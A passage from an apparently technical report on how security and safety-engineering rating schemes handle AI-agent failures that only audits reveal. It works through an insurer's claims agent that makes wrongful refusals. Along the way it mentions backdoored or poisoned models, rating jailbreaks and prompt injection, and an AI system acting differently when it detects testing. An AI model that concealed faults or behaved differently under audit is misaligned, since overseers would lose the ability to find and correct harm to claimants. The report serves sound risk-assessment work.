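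- For attacks that extract information, it depends on how confidential the information is.

Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, but has no criterion for whether anyone would notice the attack.

The rating of the insurer's website flaw, which lets a customer edit other people's claim notes, depends on its category. The flaw is critical if the edited notes make the agent perform a privileged action on another user's behalf without that user doing anything. If the notes only influence what the agent writes, Microsoft treats the flaw as a content-related issue, gives it no severity level in this table and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. A rater could argue for either category, because a refusal is both a piece of writing and a decision that costs someone money. The table does not cover refusals that the agent produces by itself.

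Microsoft's rule for corrupted training data is more helpful for hidden failures. If an attacker poisons a model, the flaw is critical when the model makes decisions about other people and low when its decisions affect only the attacker. A concealed backdoor in the insurer's agent would therefore get the highest rating because it could harm other people, without a separate factor for concealment. But the rating would be the same whether the insurer found the backdoor within an hour or after a year.

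### What Opacity measures

OWASP's rubric gives an agent 0 for Opacity if its actions are fully traceable, 0.5 if the logs are patchy or the reasoning is a black box, and 1 if nobody can trace why it acted. Opacity measures how well people can explain an action once they look at it, but not detectability, which is whether they have a reason to look.

Suppose the insurer improves its agent's records until a rater lowers Opacity from 0.5 to 0. The score falls from 7.1 to 6.9, which moves it from high to medium, but the wrong refusals still go unnoticed. The records would help reviewers once an audit had begun. OWASP's older method is stricter and gives almost no credit for a log that nobody reviews.

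OWASP's examples apply Opacity more loosely than the rubric defines it. Goal drift gets a 1 because outside monitoring does not show it, and a compromised software library gets a 1 because it looks just like the genuine one. Both reasons are about how hard the failure is to detect. A rater who followed these examples would also give the insurer's agent a 1, and its score would be 7.4. All ten examples have Opacity at 1, so a rater can't learn from them when a lower value is right.

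AIVSS also has no factor for how long a failure has lasted. The closest is persistence, which the rubric defines as the agent's memory. In the missing-logs example, OWASP instead bases persistence on the exposure window, setting it to 0.5 because the gaps last until somebody fixes the defect. This adds about 0.2 to the score. Under the rubric's definition, the insurer's agent scores 7.1 whether its wrong refusals have gone on for one month or three.

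### Credit for safeguards

Safeguards can move the score more than anything else the rater decides after the base score. In the memory-poisoning example, the score falls from 8.9 to 7.4 if the company rates its safeguards as partial, and to 5.9 if it rates them as strong. The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS base, so a flaw with strong safeguards can score at most 6.7, which is in the medium band. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the final result, but one of its examples has a base of 9.4 and would score 6.6 with strong safeguards.

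Safeguards earn this credit only if they are effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real operating conditions. Safeguards that nobody has validated against realistic misuse count as partial at best. The default is no credit, so the rater must show that the safeguards materially reduce either the ease of exploitation or the impact before giving any.

This default makes particular sense for failures that only an audit can find. A working monitor with nothing to report looks the same as one that misses everything, so an absence of alarms should not count as validation. But OWASP's definitions do not specify how many tests are enough or who should run them, so a three-point drop can depend on one person's view of the evidence. For these failures, that evidence would have to come from an audit.

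OWASP calls the lower limit of 0.67 provisional. The scheme's designers agreed on the number among themselves and intend to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards perform. They set a limit because agents behave in ways that tested safeguards cannot fully account for, but they do not yet have data to support the value they chose. The organisations' reports may also overstate how well safeguards work, because an organisation can only count the failures it has noticed.

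### Likelihood from reported incidents

A score built from incident records does not require an attacker. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, into 29 groups and scores each group from 0 to 1. One group, "Lack of Monitoring / Audit Trails", has 12 incidents.

The score is a weighted sum:

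CORTEX score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U is 1 − e^(−3 × L × I), where L is likelihood and I is impact, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other terms describe the sensitivity of the setting (C), the level of governance and regulation (G), technical exposure (T), public reach (E) and the risk that remains after safeguards (R). For a general-purpose assistant open to the public, these five terms add the same 0.438 to every group's score, so the groups' scores differ only because of U.

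Muhammad and colleagues give missing audit trails a likelihood of 1 out of 5 and an impact of 3 out of 5. The resulting score, 0.543, is rated moderate and is among their five lowest. Discriminatory outcomes score highest, at 0.770. The likelihood depends on how often a kind of failure appears in the database compared with the others. Operators without an audit trail would struggle to discover and report failures, so the count would likely be low even if the problem were common. With a likelihood of 5 and the same impact, the score would be 0.730, which is rated high.

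Muhammad and colleagues use simulations to show how uncertain their scores are. They vary likelihood and impact by up to 10% in either direction, with smaller changes to the other terms, and 90% of the simulated scores for missing audit trails are at or below 0.555. The simulations don't account for incidents that never reached the database, which could make the true likelihood several times higher.

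Missing logs also raise the scores of all the other groups through R. Muhammad and colleagues suggest an R of 0.75 to 0.85 for systems that lack controls such as logging and human oversight, compared with 0.60 for the general assistant. Raising R from 0.60 to 0.85 adds about 0.04 to each score, so poor visibility at least counts as a reason for concern about every failure in the system. However, the paper is inconsistent about what a low R means. It treats a low R as a sign of weak controls when it discusses poisoned training data and leaked personal data, but a low R reduces the score under its formula.

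An external audit can push the CORTEX score in opposite directions. It may justify a lower R, but a company whose AI management is externally audited also gets a G between 0.85 and 1.00, compared with 0.75 for the general assistant. If an audit regime lowers R from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises G from 0.75 to 0.95, the score doesn't change. CORTEX uses a high G both to reflect that regulators consider a use dangerous, which makes sense, and to penalize a company for being well audited, which makes less sense.

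### Do general scores separate one AI attack from another?

Few researchers have tested how the general schemes perform on AI systems. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) applied four of them to 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The types included jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions), prompt injection and poisoned training data. The schemes were CVSS 3.1, DREAD, OWASP's Risk Rating and SSVC, which uses a decision tree instead of a score, with outcomes from "defer" to "immediate".

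Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, rated every attack. The researchers averaged the ratings for each factor and checked the models' reasoning. For numerical factors, they measured spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For factors with fixed categories, they used entropy, which is higher when the ratings are spread more evenly over the categories. The ratings varied little between attacks, and the researchers concluded that many factors are poorly suited to rating attacks on language models, especially factors with a fixed set of values, as in CVSS.

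The researchers rated eight white-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can see inside the model. Under SSVC, six of them fall in the "immediate" category. On intrusion detection, one of the factors in OWASP's Risk Rating, seven score 5 and one scores 4. Black-box jailbreaks, which don't need that access, score between 6 and 8. The detection factor separates the two types but hardly distinguishes between attacks of the same type. One likely reason is that the researchers rated how difficult each attack is to detect, while OWASP's scale is based on whether the operator logs and reviews activity. An attack taken from a research paper has no operator, so the raters had little information on which to base a score.

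Low variation in the scores does not prove that the schemes are inadequate, because the 56 attacks may be similar in severity and the study has no independent ranking to compare the scores with. Averaging the ratings of three models also narrows the spread. The scoring is inconsistent too. Four of the white-box jailbreaks have identical CVSS metrics, which should give them identical scores under the formula, yet three score 7.5 and one scores 7.1. The researchers tested their method on nine ordinary software flaws with published ratings. The models matched every CVSS metric for seven of the nine, but the full SSVC ratings for only one, and some of the published ratings may have been in their training data. All three models are much less capable than current ones. Every case in the study involves an attacker.

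The study also shows that raters easily confuse discoverability with detectability. GPT-4o first gave one jailbreak 8 out of 10 for discoverability in DREAD because it scored how well researchers knew the threat, and it lowered the score to 5 after a correction. Mansour Bahar and Wazan made a similar mistake. They gave black-box jailbreaks middling ratings for discoverability and concluded from the DREAD scores that these attacks are "challenging to detect", although DREAD does not rate detection.

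## How do safety engineers account for faults that stay hidden until a test?

Most of the failures that safety engineers deal with have no attacker. A valve rusts, a sensor drifts or a worker mounts a part crookedly, and somebody has to decide beforehand how much effort each failure deserves. Safety engineers' methods therefore suit the insurer's wrong refusals better than the security scores do. Car makers, process plants and aviation regulators have explicit methods for handling faults that go unnoticed at first. In this section, severity again means the harm from a single event, and "total loss" means the harm that builds up until someone finds the fault.

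### Detection as one rating in three

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways in which a product or a manufacturing step can go wrong and rates each one. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the idea to 1949 and a US military standard, and credits Ford with bringing it into the car industry in the 1970s. Each failure gets three ratings from 1 to 10:

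- **Severity** is how bad the effect is. A 10 means danger to people without warning, and a 1 means an effect that customers hardly notice.
- **Occurrence** is how often the cause of the failure arises.
- **Detection** is how well the existing checks catch the failure or its cause. A 1 means they almost always catch it, and a 10 means they almost never do.

Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams traditionally start with the failures that have the highest RPNs. Poor detection raises the RPN as much as high severity does. Better inspection lowers the detection rating but not the severity rating, because a failure that inspection misses does the same harm as before.

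Suppose the insurer's team rates wrong refusals 5 for severity and 4 for occurrence. In a factory, detection mainly means catching a bad part before it reaches the customer. Nothing catches a wrong refusal before the letter goes out, so detection gets a 10 and the RPN is 200. The quarterly audit doesn't lower the detection rating, because the reviewers look at claims the agent has already settled. On this reading, the rating would be 10 whether they came every week or once in ten years, so it measures whether the insurer would stop a wrong refusal but not how long the fault goes on producing them.

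### Why the car industry dropped the product

Like CVSS scores, the ratings are only ranks. Multiplying them treats ranks as quantities and can put failures in the wrong order. A life-threatening failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection has an RPN of 40. A moderate failure rated 4 on all three has an RPN of 64 and gets attention first. Quality Digest (2020) describes two failures that tie at 240. The first is rated 10, 8 and 3, so inspectors catch nearly all the bad parts, but the few that escape can kill. The second is rated 3, 8 and 10, so nearly all the bad parts escape, but at worst they annoy the customer.

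The industry knew about this weakness for years. Older practice required teams to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. AIAG (2008), the manual of the North American car industry's standards body, suggested that teams should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low, as AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* explains. Teams read the priority from a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection. Barsalou reprints the whole table, and this is the part for severities of 9 and 10:

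| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |

A high priority requires the team to improve something or to write down a strong reason why the present controls are enough, while a low priority requires no action. The table gives both failures from the first example a low priority, so the life-threatening one ties with the middling one instead of ranking below it. The life-threatening failure gets a low priority because it is rare and the checks for it are good.

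Detection has the least weight overall, but it matters a great deal for severe, rare failures, the ones for which an operator is most likely to depend on an audit. When severity is 9 or 10 and occurrence is 2 or 3, the detection rating alone can move the priority from low to high. No other combination in Barsalou's table spans all three priority levels. Quality Digest adds that human inspection cannot earn a detection rating better than 6, so if only people check for one of these failures, its priority is at least medium.

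Elsewhere in the table, good detection does little to lower the action priority. Quality Digest gives the example of a drill press where workers had to line up each part by eye, and rates misalignment 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection. The factory then wired the press so that it would not start unless the part touched all three reference surfaces, and mounting errors disappeared. The new detection rating of 2 would cut the RPN from 448 to 112, but the action priority stays high because workers still misplace the parts as often as before.

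Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 random sets of ratings, using an RPN of 100 as the threshold for action. Of the 3,199 sets with a high priority, 249 had an RPN below the threshold. Another 625 sets had an RPN above the threshold but a low priority. Real failures do not have random ratings, so these counts do not measure how often the methods would disagree in a factory.

The table gives the insurer's wrong refusals a medium priority. An automatic check that reread each claim before the letter went out would reduce that to low if it had a detection rating of 3. The handbook's supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response is closer to the insurer's problem because it covers faults that arise while the product is in use. SAE International's (2021) FMEA standard also includes this analysis and gives rating criteria for frequency and monitoring. However, a rating from 1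 to 10 is only a rank, so an operator who wants to know how much harm a hidden fault will do needs a measure with a unit.

### Equipment that waits for an emergency

A shutdown valve on a process plant's pipeline may stand open for years, but it must close if something goes wrong. If it has seized open, it looks the same as a working valve. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, this is a dangerous undetected failure. It is dangerous because the protection no longer works, and undetected because the automatic diagnostics do not reveal it. Staff find it with a proof test, for instance by closing the valve.

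Engineers calculate the average unavailability, which is the share of time for which the protection is out of order without anyone knowing. If the valve fails at a rate of λ per year and staff test it every T years, the chance that it fails between two tests is about λT, provided this is small. The failure can begin at any point between the tests, so on average it lasts half the interval, T/2. The valve is therefore out of order for a share λT × (T/2) ÷ T of the time:

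average unavailability ≈ λT/2

With λ = 0.01 and a test every year, this is 0.005, or just under two days a year. If an emergency arises at a random moment, the chance that the valve fails to close is also 0.005.

This result requires a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen say that the test must reproduce the circumstances of a real emergency and reveal every dangerous undetected failure without causing new ones, and that the repair must leave the equipment as good as new. They consider these conditions unrealistic, though close enough to reality in some cases. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) call the assumption that a test reveals every such failure "overly optimistic for many applications", because staff often cannot disturb a running process on purpose, or doing so would be dangerous.

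Engineers allow for imperfect tests by dividing the faults into two groups. The test reveals a share C, called the test coverage, and the remaining faults stay hidden for the lifetime L of the equipment. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives the formula:

average unavailability ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

Rausand and Lundteigen use the same formula but replace the lifetime with the time between complete overhauls, since an overhaul also ends the hidden faults. The table shows what happens to the valve. λ is 0.01 in every row, and L is 10 years in every row except the fourth.

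| Testing regime | Faults the test can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal | Average unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test, C = 1 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Yearly test, C = 0.7 | 0.0035 | 0.0150 | 0.0185 |
| Test every six months, C = 0.7 | 0.0018 | 0.0150 | 0.0168 |
| Yearly test, C = 0.7, overhaul after 5 years | 0.0035 | 0.0075 | 0.0110 |
| Yearly test, C = 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 | 0.0095 |

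In the second row, the test misses only 30% of the faults, but these cause about 80% of the unavailability because they last ten times as long. Testing twice as often therefore helps little, and a test that finds more kinds of fault, or an earlier overhaul, helps far more. An operator that reports only how often it audits a system leaves out a more important number, the share of faults the audit can find.

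The coverage is partly a matter of judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a partial test that moves a valve by up to about 15% of its travel, which is enough to show whether the valve has stuck and doesn't stop production. To estimate the coverage, engineers take each known kind of failure, multiply how far the test can reveal it by how far they can trust the result, and weight the product by how common that failure is. The insurer could separate the same two factors. How far the audit can reveal a wrong refusal depends on whether the claim file holds the facts that prove it wrong, and trust in the result corresponds to the 80% chance that a reviewer recognises a wrong refusal.

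### Latent failures in aircraft

Aircraft have backups, so a hidden failure usually does no harm by itself, but it removes a backup and becomes dangerous when something else breaks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure "latent" if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. A latent failure is "significant" if, combined with one or more other specific failures or events, it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

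FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets out the current rule for airliners and other large aeroplanes, which took effect in September 2024. Earlier FAA regulations did not stop a manufacturer from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. Inspections for significant latent failures were an industry practice that the regulations did not require. The new rule makes several demands:

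1. The manufacturer must eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical. Where this is not practical, it must minimise the time for which the failure stays hidden. An exemption applies if the system would meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions even with the latent failure already present.
2. Stricter conditions apply if two failures together could cause a catastrophe and either of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that it cannot practically make the design more tolerant of faults.
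3. In such a case, once one latent failure is present, the probability that later failures complete the catastrophe must be remote.
4. For each failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), shows how the limits combine. The rule allows a catastrophe about once in a billion flight hours. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, the second failure may occur no more than about once in a million flight hours. If the second part fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of the hidden failure must stay below 1 in 10,000.

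These limits determine how often mechanics have to inspect. After about 1,000 flight hours, a part that fails once in a million hours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed, so a check at that interval keeps it within the limit. The manufacturer must include these checks in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance tasks. The guidance allows exceptions to the 1 in 1,000 limit. If frequent checks would mean complicated work beside the runway that mechanics might get wrong, it is safer to wait until the aircraft reaches a suitable workshop.

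In its guidance, the FAA considers periodic checks an undesirable way to find significant latent failures and does not accept them in place of practical and reliable monitoring. By that standard, the insurer could rely on a quarterly review to find wrong refusals only after showing that no practical and reliable monitor could catch them. The FAA also treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition in its own right, and normally classes it as major. When engineers classify the severity of other failures, they may consider whether the crew would recognise them in time to act, so severity in aviation can depend partly on detection.

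### How long the insurer's fault lasts

A seized valve does harm only if an emergency comes while it is seized, and a latent aircraft failure does harm only if something else goes wrong. The insurer's fault does harm on its own. It produces about 10 wrong refusals a month for as long as it lasts, so the total loss depends on the exposure window.

The average window can be calculated from the time T between audits and the probability d that an audit finds the fault. This assumes that the fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two audits and that each audit has the same chance of finding it, independent of the other audits.

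1. The average wait from the start of the fault to the first audit is T/2.
2. The average number of audits needed to find the fault is 1/d.
3. Every audit after the first adds a further T to the window, which makes (1/d − 1) × T on average.

Adding the two waits gives:

mean exposure window = T/2 + (1/d − 1)T = T(1/d − 1/2)

If every audit succeeds, d is 1 and the window is T/2, as for the valve with a perfect test.

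For the insurer, T is three months, and each check exposes the fault with a probability of 0.0008, which is the error rate of 0.001 times the reviewer's 0.8. The audit fails only if all 600 checks fail:

d = 1 − (1 − 0.0008)^600 ≈ 0.38

The sensitivity of the whole audit is therefore only 38%, compared with 80% for a single wrong refusal. The mean window is 3 × (1/0.38 − 1/2), or about 6.4 months. During this time the agent wrongly refuses about 64 claims and the claimants lose about $127,000. An audit that always found the fault would reduce the mean window to 1.5 months, the wrong refusals to 15 and the loss to $30,000. Some windows are much longer than the mean, since about one fault in seven would go undetected through four audits in a row.

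The same formula shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Audit | Chance that it finds the fault | Mean window | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 claims every three months | 38% | 6.4 months | $127,000 |
| 200 claims every month | 15% | 6.3 months | $125,000 |
| 600 claims every three months, reviewers never err | 45% | 5.1 months | $103,000 |
| 1,200 claims every three months | 62% | 3.4 months | $67,000 |
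| 600 claims every month | 38% | 2.1 months | $42,000 |
| Every audit finds the fault | 100% | 1.5 months | $30,000 |

The number of claims reviewers check per month has the largest effect on the loss. Spreading the same number of checks over more audits has almost no effect. Even faultless reviewers reduce the loss by only about a fifth, because most samples of 600 claims contain one wrong refusal or none.

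These figures assume that a later audit can find what an earlier one missed. Rausand and Lundteigen note that "test coverage" can mean either the share of faults that a test can reveal or the chance that a test reveals a fault that is present. They set the difference aside, but it can change the results a lot. With a coverage of 0.7 in the second sense, a valve fault lasts 1/0.7 − 1/2 = 0.93 years on average with yearly tests, and the unavailability is about 0.0093. That is half the earlier figure of 0.0185, because next year's test may catch what this year's missed.

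The insurer may have faults of both kinds. If a reviewer overlooks a misread clause because she is tired, another reviewer may spot the next case. If the review process cannot reveal a fault, the fault lasts until the insurer replaces the agent or asks the claimants. The mean of 6.4 months applies only to faults that the reviewers can detect.

### Where AI differs from a valve

Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from handbooks that record how many similar valves have failed. An insurer with a new agent has no such record, and its monitoring does not flag the failures it would need to count. Even so, a large error in the rate may barely change the estimated total loss. If the fault affected 1 valid claim in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, an audit would have only a 5% chance of finding it, and the mean window would exceed five years. But the fault would also do harm a tenth as fast,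 so the total loss would be about $125,000, almost the same as before.

For rare faults, the number of wrong refusals before discovery is roughly the number of claims settled for each one checked, here 50, divided by the reviewer's 80% detection rate, or about 62. This rule does not hold for common faults. At 1 wrong refusal in 100, the first audit almost always finds the fault, but the loss is still about $305,000 because 100 claims a month are wrongly refused before then. The insurer also does not know how often new faults begin, which affects the expected loss per year but not the exposure window.

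Updates are another problem for the formulas. The valve calculation uses one failure rate for the equipment's whole life and treats overhauled equipment as new. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new version may remove an old fault, keep it or introduce another. If the insurer's supplier issued an update every three months, a typical fault would pass through two updates before an audit found it. The earlier audits would have examined a version no longer in use, so their results could not simply be added to those of later audits.

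Copies of a model also tend to fail together. Safety engineers often install two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently, with λ = 0.01 and a perfect yearly test, both are out of order about (λT)²/3 of the time, or 0.00003. IEC 61508 adds a term for failures with a common cause. If one failure in ten disables both valves at once, that fraction rises to about 0.0005, and if every failure does, it is 0.005, the same as with one valve. Two copies of the same model are close to that last case, because they have learned the same things and are likely to misread the same clause. An insurer that used a second copy of its agent to check the first would gain much less than if the two failed independently.

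Shared causes affect the audit sample too. The 38% figure assumes that wrong refusals are spread evenly over the claims. If the agent goes wrong only on storm damage, reviewers who check the first 600 claims of a calm week may find no wrong refusals, while a stormy month could produce dozens. The average rate of 1 in 1,000 would still be correct over the year, but an audit's chance of finding a wrong refusal would depend on the weather during the period it sampled.

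Finally, a perfect proof test reproduces the conditions of a real emergency. Testing a valve doesn't change whether it closes or sticks, but an AI system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The insurer's reviewers reduce this problem by checking ordinary claims after the agent has settled them, provided that the agent cannot tell from a claim that an audit has begun.

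## Should a failure be rated more severe because it is hard to detect?

Aviation rules, the car industry's tables and OWASP's likelihood score all take detection into account, but in different parts of the rating. The dispute over hidden AI failures is largely about which part it belongs in. Two raters can agree that a wrong refusal costs a claimant $2,000 and that the insurer should have found the fault sooner, but still disagree about which score should change. In this section, severity means the harm from a single event, except in the proposal that redefines it as the harm over a whole episode.

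### Four places to put detection

The simplest proposal keeps detectability out of severity, as FIRST does in its base score for software flaws. A wrong refusal costs the claimant $2,000 whether the insurer notices it that afternoon or never. If severity depended on detection, the rating would fall whenever the insurer switched on a monitor, even though each refusal did as much harm as before. Separate ratings also let people divide the work, because claims staff can estimate what a refusal costs without knowing anything about monitoring.

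OWASP does the opposite in its Risk Rating Methodology, where poor intrusion detection raises the likelihood score, which in turn raises what OWASP calls the overall risk severity. If the impact is medium, raising the likelihood from medium to high also raises the overall rating from medium to high. The best argument for a modifier like this is that managers act on the final rating, so a warning about detection in a separate report may change nothing. A modifier also needs little data, because an operator who can't estimate the exposure window in months will usually know whether anybody reads the logs.

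A third proposal redefines severity as the total harm from the start of a fault until its discovery. A longer delay already means more harm, so severity needs no modifier. The result is in dollars, so nobody has to invent a weight. Boston and colleagues come close to this in their triage method, which replaces FMEA's detection rating with exposure. Exposure covers how much of the system a failure affects and how long the effects last, but they still rate it separately from severity. The FAA goes a little further by letting engineers consider whether a crew would recognise a failure in time to act.

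The last proposal leaves the severity rating unchanged and uses detectability to decide what the operator does next. SSVC, the decision-tree method that Mansour Bahar and Wazan tried on language models, could work this way. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) created it in 2019 with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers determine a priority label. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the label recommends an action, unlike a numerical score. This is the main attraction for hidden failures, because the right response may be to install a monitor or recheck old cases, and a higher score wouldn't specify either action.

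### What the decision tree does today

In its guide to SSVC, CISA (2022) asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the affected system matters to essential work and public well-being. CISA uses the answers to assign one of four labels, *Track*, *Track\**, *Attend* or *Act*. *Track* means repair on the normal schedule, and *Act* means repair as soon as possible with senior leaders involved.

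None of the questions is about whether the operator would notice an attack. The exploitation question has the same weakness as Exploit Maturity in CVSS, since its lowest value, "none", applies when there is no evidence of exploitation and no public demonstration of an attack. The flaw that lets customers edit other people's claim notes needs a login, which usually rules out automation, and gives the attacker only partial control, but claims handling is essential to an insurer. The label is *Attend* if there are reliable public reports of attacks and *Track* if there is no such evidence, even if a customer has been editing notes for months. CISA also has no "unknown" value. Its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption from past events, which CISA admits requires reliable historical evidence that operators rarely have for failures they can't see.

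Users can change the tree. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* allows a community to define and add a new question, so insurers could agree on one about detectability. But CISA's questions already produce 36 combinations of answers, and even a yes-or-no question would double that to 72. CERT/CC suggests that a tree with four outcomes may be too big if it has more than 60 combinations. However, it also accepts a question that seldom changes the result if the question separates a few important cases, and a question about detectability fits that description reasonably well.

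A rating scheme that adds a question about detectability must also specify whether being easy to detect raises or lowers priority. In SEI's secure coding standard, it raises priority because it lowers the remediation cost. SEI multiplies values for severity, likelihood and remediation cost, with lower costs getting higher values. Two Java rules have the same severity and likelihood, and violations of both are hard to repair automatically, but the rule whose violations are detectable has a priority of 12 and the other has 6. This is sensible for a team choosing which coding rules to enforce first, but a team deciding where to send auditors would want hard-to-detect failures to have higher priority.

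### Two faults that differ only in when someone notices

Suppose the insurer has two faults, each causing 10 wrong refusals a month, and each refusal costs $2,000. The insurer notices one fault after a day, and that fault costs about $670 on average. The other is the running example, which lasts 6.4 months on average and costs $127,000. OWASP's method requires an attacker, so its entries in the table are for a case in which a malicious customer causes the refusals through the flaw in the claim notes.

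| Proposal | Found in a day | Found by the quarterly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per event | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| OWASP's modifier | Likelihood 4.25, medium | Likelihood 5.25, medium |
| Total harm | $670 | $127,000 |
| Decision tree with a question on detection | $2,000, repair as normal | $2,000, repair, recheck old claims and add a monitor |

Harm per event gives the two faults the same rating, although one costs about 190 times as much. Whether that is a problem depends on what the rating is for. Once the insurer knows about both faults, an equal rating is right for deciding which to repair first, because leaving either one in place costs $20,000 a month and the past delay can't be undone. An equal rating is wrong for deciding where to put monitors and audits before anyone has found the faults. It is also wrong for planning compensation, since the hidden fault leaves about 64 claimants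 to repay and the other usually leaves none.

OWASP's modifier again leaves the likelihood in the medium band. Users can weight the factors and tune the weights against expert ratings, so an insurer could make the modifier's effect bigger, but no single size is right for all audit-only failures. The ratio between the two losses is the exposure window in days. Under the same quarterly audit, the ratio is about 46 for a fault that affects 1 claim in 100, 190 for 1 in 1,000 and 1,900 for 1 in 10,000, but all three faults would get the same modifier.

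Rating the two faults by total harm distinguishes them without a modifier. However, the insurer must estimate the error rate and the audit's sensitivity, and both are hard to estimate for a failure that no monitor flags. The rating also depends on the audit schedule, not just the agent. If reviewers checked 1,200 claims a quarter instead of 600, the same fault would be about half as severe. And because total harm already includes the error rate, a rater who multiplies the total by the number of refusals counts frequency twice. The rater can still multiply by how often new faults begin, but not by any other likelihood.

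### A leak that happens once

Wrong refusals do steady harm, so each month they go undetected adds the same amount of harm. A leak of secret data, however, may happen only once. Suppose the agent posts customers' medical files on a public page, strangers copy them within minutes, and the harm comes to $1 million. A six-month delay in discovering the leak would add little to that harm, though the insurer should still find out so that it can warn the customers and prevent a repeat.

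If the agent leaks access keys instead, the insurer can prevent the harm by cancelling them, if it finds the leak before someone uses them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records a research demonstration in which 11,908 credentials still worked, and the affected vendors replaced or revoked the keys. In another record, someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone abuses the insurer's keys, at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 after one day and about $850,000 after 190 days. It then levels off because someone has probably used the keys by then.

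| Failure (invented figures) | Found in a day | Found after 190 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical files, copied at once | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Access keys, 1% chance of abuse a day | $10,000 | $850,000 | 85 |
| Wrong refusals | $670 | $127,000 | 190 |

All three failures are equally hard to detect, so a uniform modifier would raise their ratings equally. It would be too large for the medical files and far too small for the refusals. The important difference is how much harm an earlier discovery could still prevent, and a decision tree could include a question about that. CISA's tree has no such question. Its "irreversible" level of public harm applies only to disasters such as multiple deaths or the collapse of a financial system, so leaked medical files would not qualify, although nobody can make them secret again.

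Applying the same severity increase to every hard-to-detect failure is misleading when those failures differ in how their harm grows or how long they stay hidden. It works best when the operator notices some failures quickly, and the rest all do steady harm and stay hidden for about the same time before an audit finds them. If all the failures are equally hard to detect, the increase raises every rating without changing their order.

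### Counting the delay twice

A team that combines two of the proposals can also count the delay twice. Suppose the insurer estimates the total loss from the wrong refusals at $127,000, which already includes the effect of the 6.4-month delay, and a visible billing fault costs $200,000 before the insurer stops it. If the team then doubles the score for the wrong refusals because they are hard to detect, their score becomes $254,000 and they rank above the billing fault, which does more harm.

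OWASP's method allows raters to mistakenly count delayed detection twice. One of its impact factors is the financial damage that an exploit will cause. A rater who imagines an attack going unnoticed for six months will rate this damage high, then choose "not logged" under intrusion detection, so the delay raises both scores. OWASP's advice to use the worst case makes this more likely, since the worst case is usually an attack that nobody notices.

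The remedy is to decide whether the harm estimate covers one event or the whole episode, and to write that down before anyone applies a modifier. A team that has already included the delay in its estimate can still have a reason to raise the score, for instance if it is unsure how long the failure will go undetected. But it should then record a wider range for the loss, so that others can see how much of the rating reflects uncertainty rather than harm.

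### Counting only the failures that someone saw

Poor detection also distorts frequency. Operators tend to estimate how often a failure happens from the cases on record, which works only if most cases get onto the record. The correction is a division:

estimated number of failures = number observed ÷ share detected

The insurer's agent settles 30,000 claims in a quarter and wrongly refuses 30 of them. Reviewers check 600 claims, or 2%, and recognise 80% of the wrong refusals among them, so the audit detects 1.6% of all wrong refusals. If it finds one, the estimated total for the quarter is 1 ÷ 0.016, or about 63, which is roughly twice the true number. An employee who records the one observed case as the total puts the rate at 1 in 30,000, which is thirty times too low.

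An estimate based on one case is unreliable, even after the correction. The audit finds nothing in about 62% of quarters, and the corrected figure for those quarters is still zero, since zero divided by 0.016 is zero. The corrected figure averages 30 only over many quarters. If the reviewers cannot recognise a fault at all, as when the crucial fact never entered the insurer's records, the share detected is zero and the formula cannot be used because it would require dividing by zero.

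Dividing each count by its detection rate matters most when a team compares different kinds of failure. If customers report every duplicate payment and the audit catches 1.6% of wrong refusals, three reported duplicates and one detected wrong refusal suggest that wrong refusals are about twenty times as common, even though the raw count is higher for duplicates. Multiplying the corrected count by the exposure window does not count detection twice, because the corrected count is the number of failures per month and the window is the number of months.

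### A failure budget that unseen failures never use

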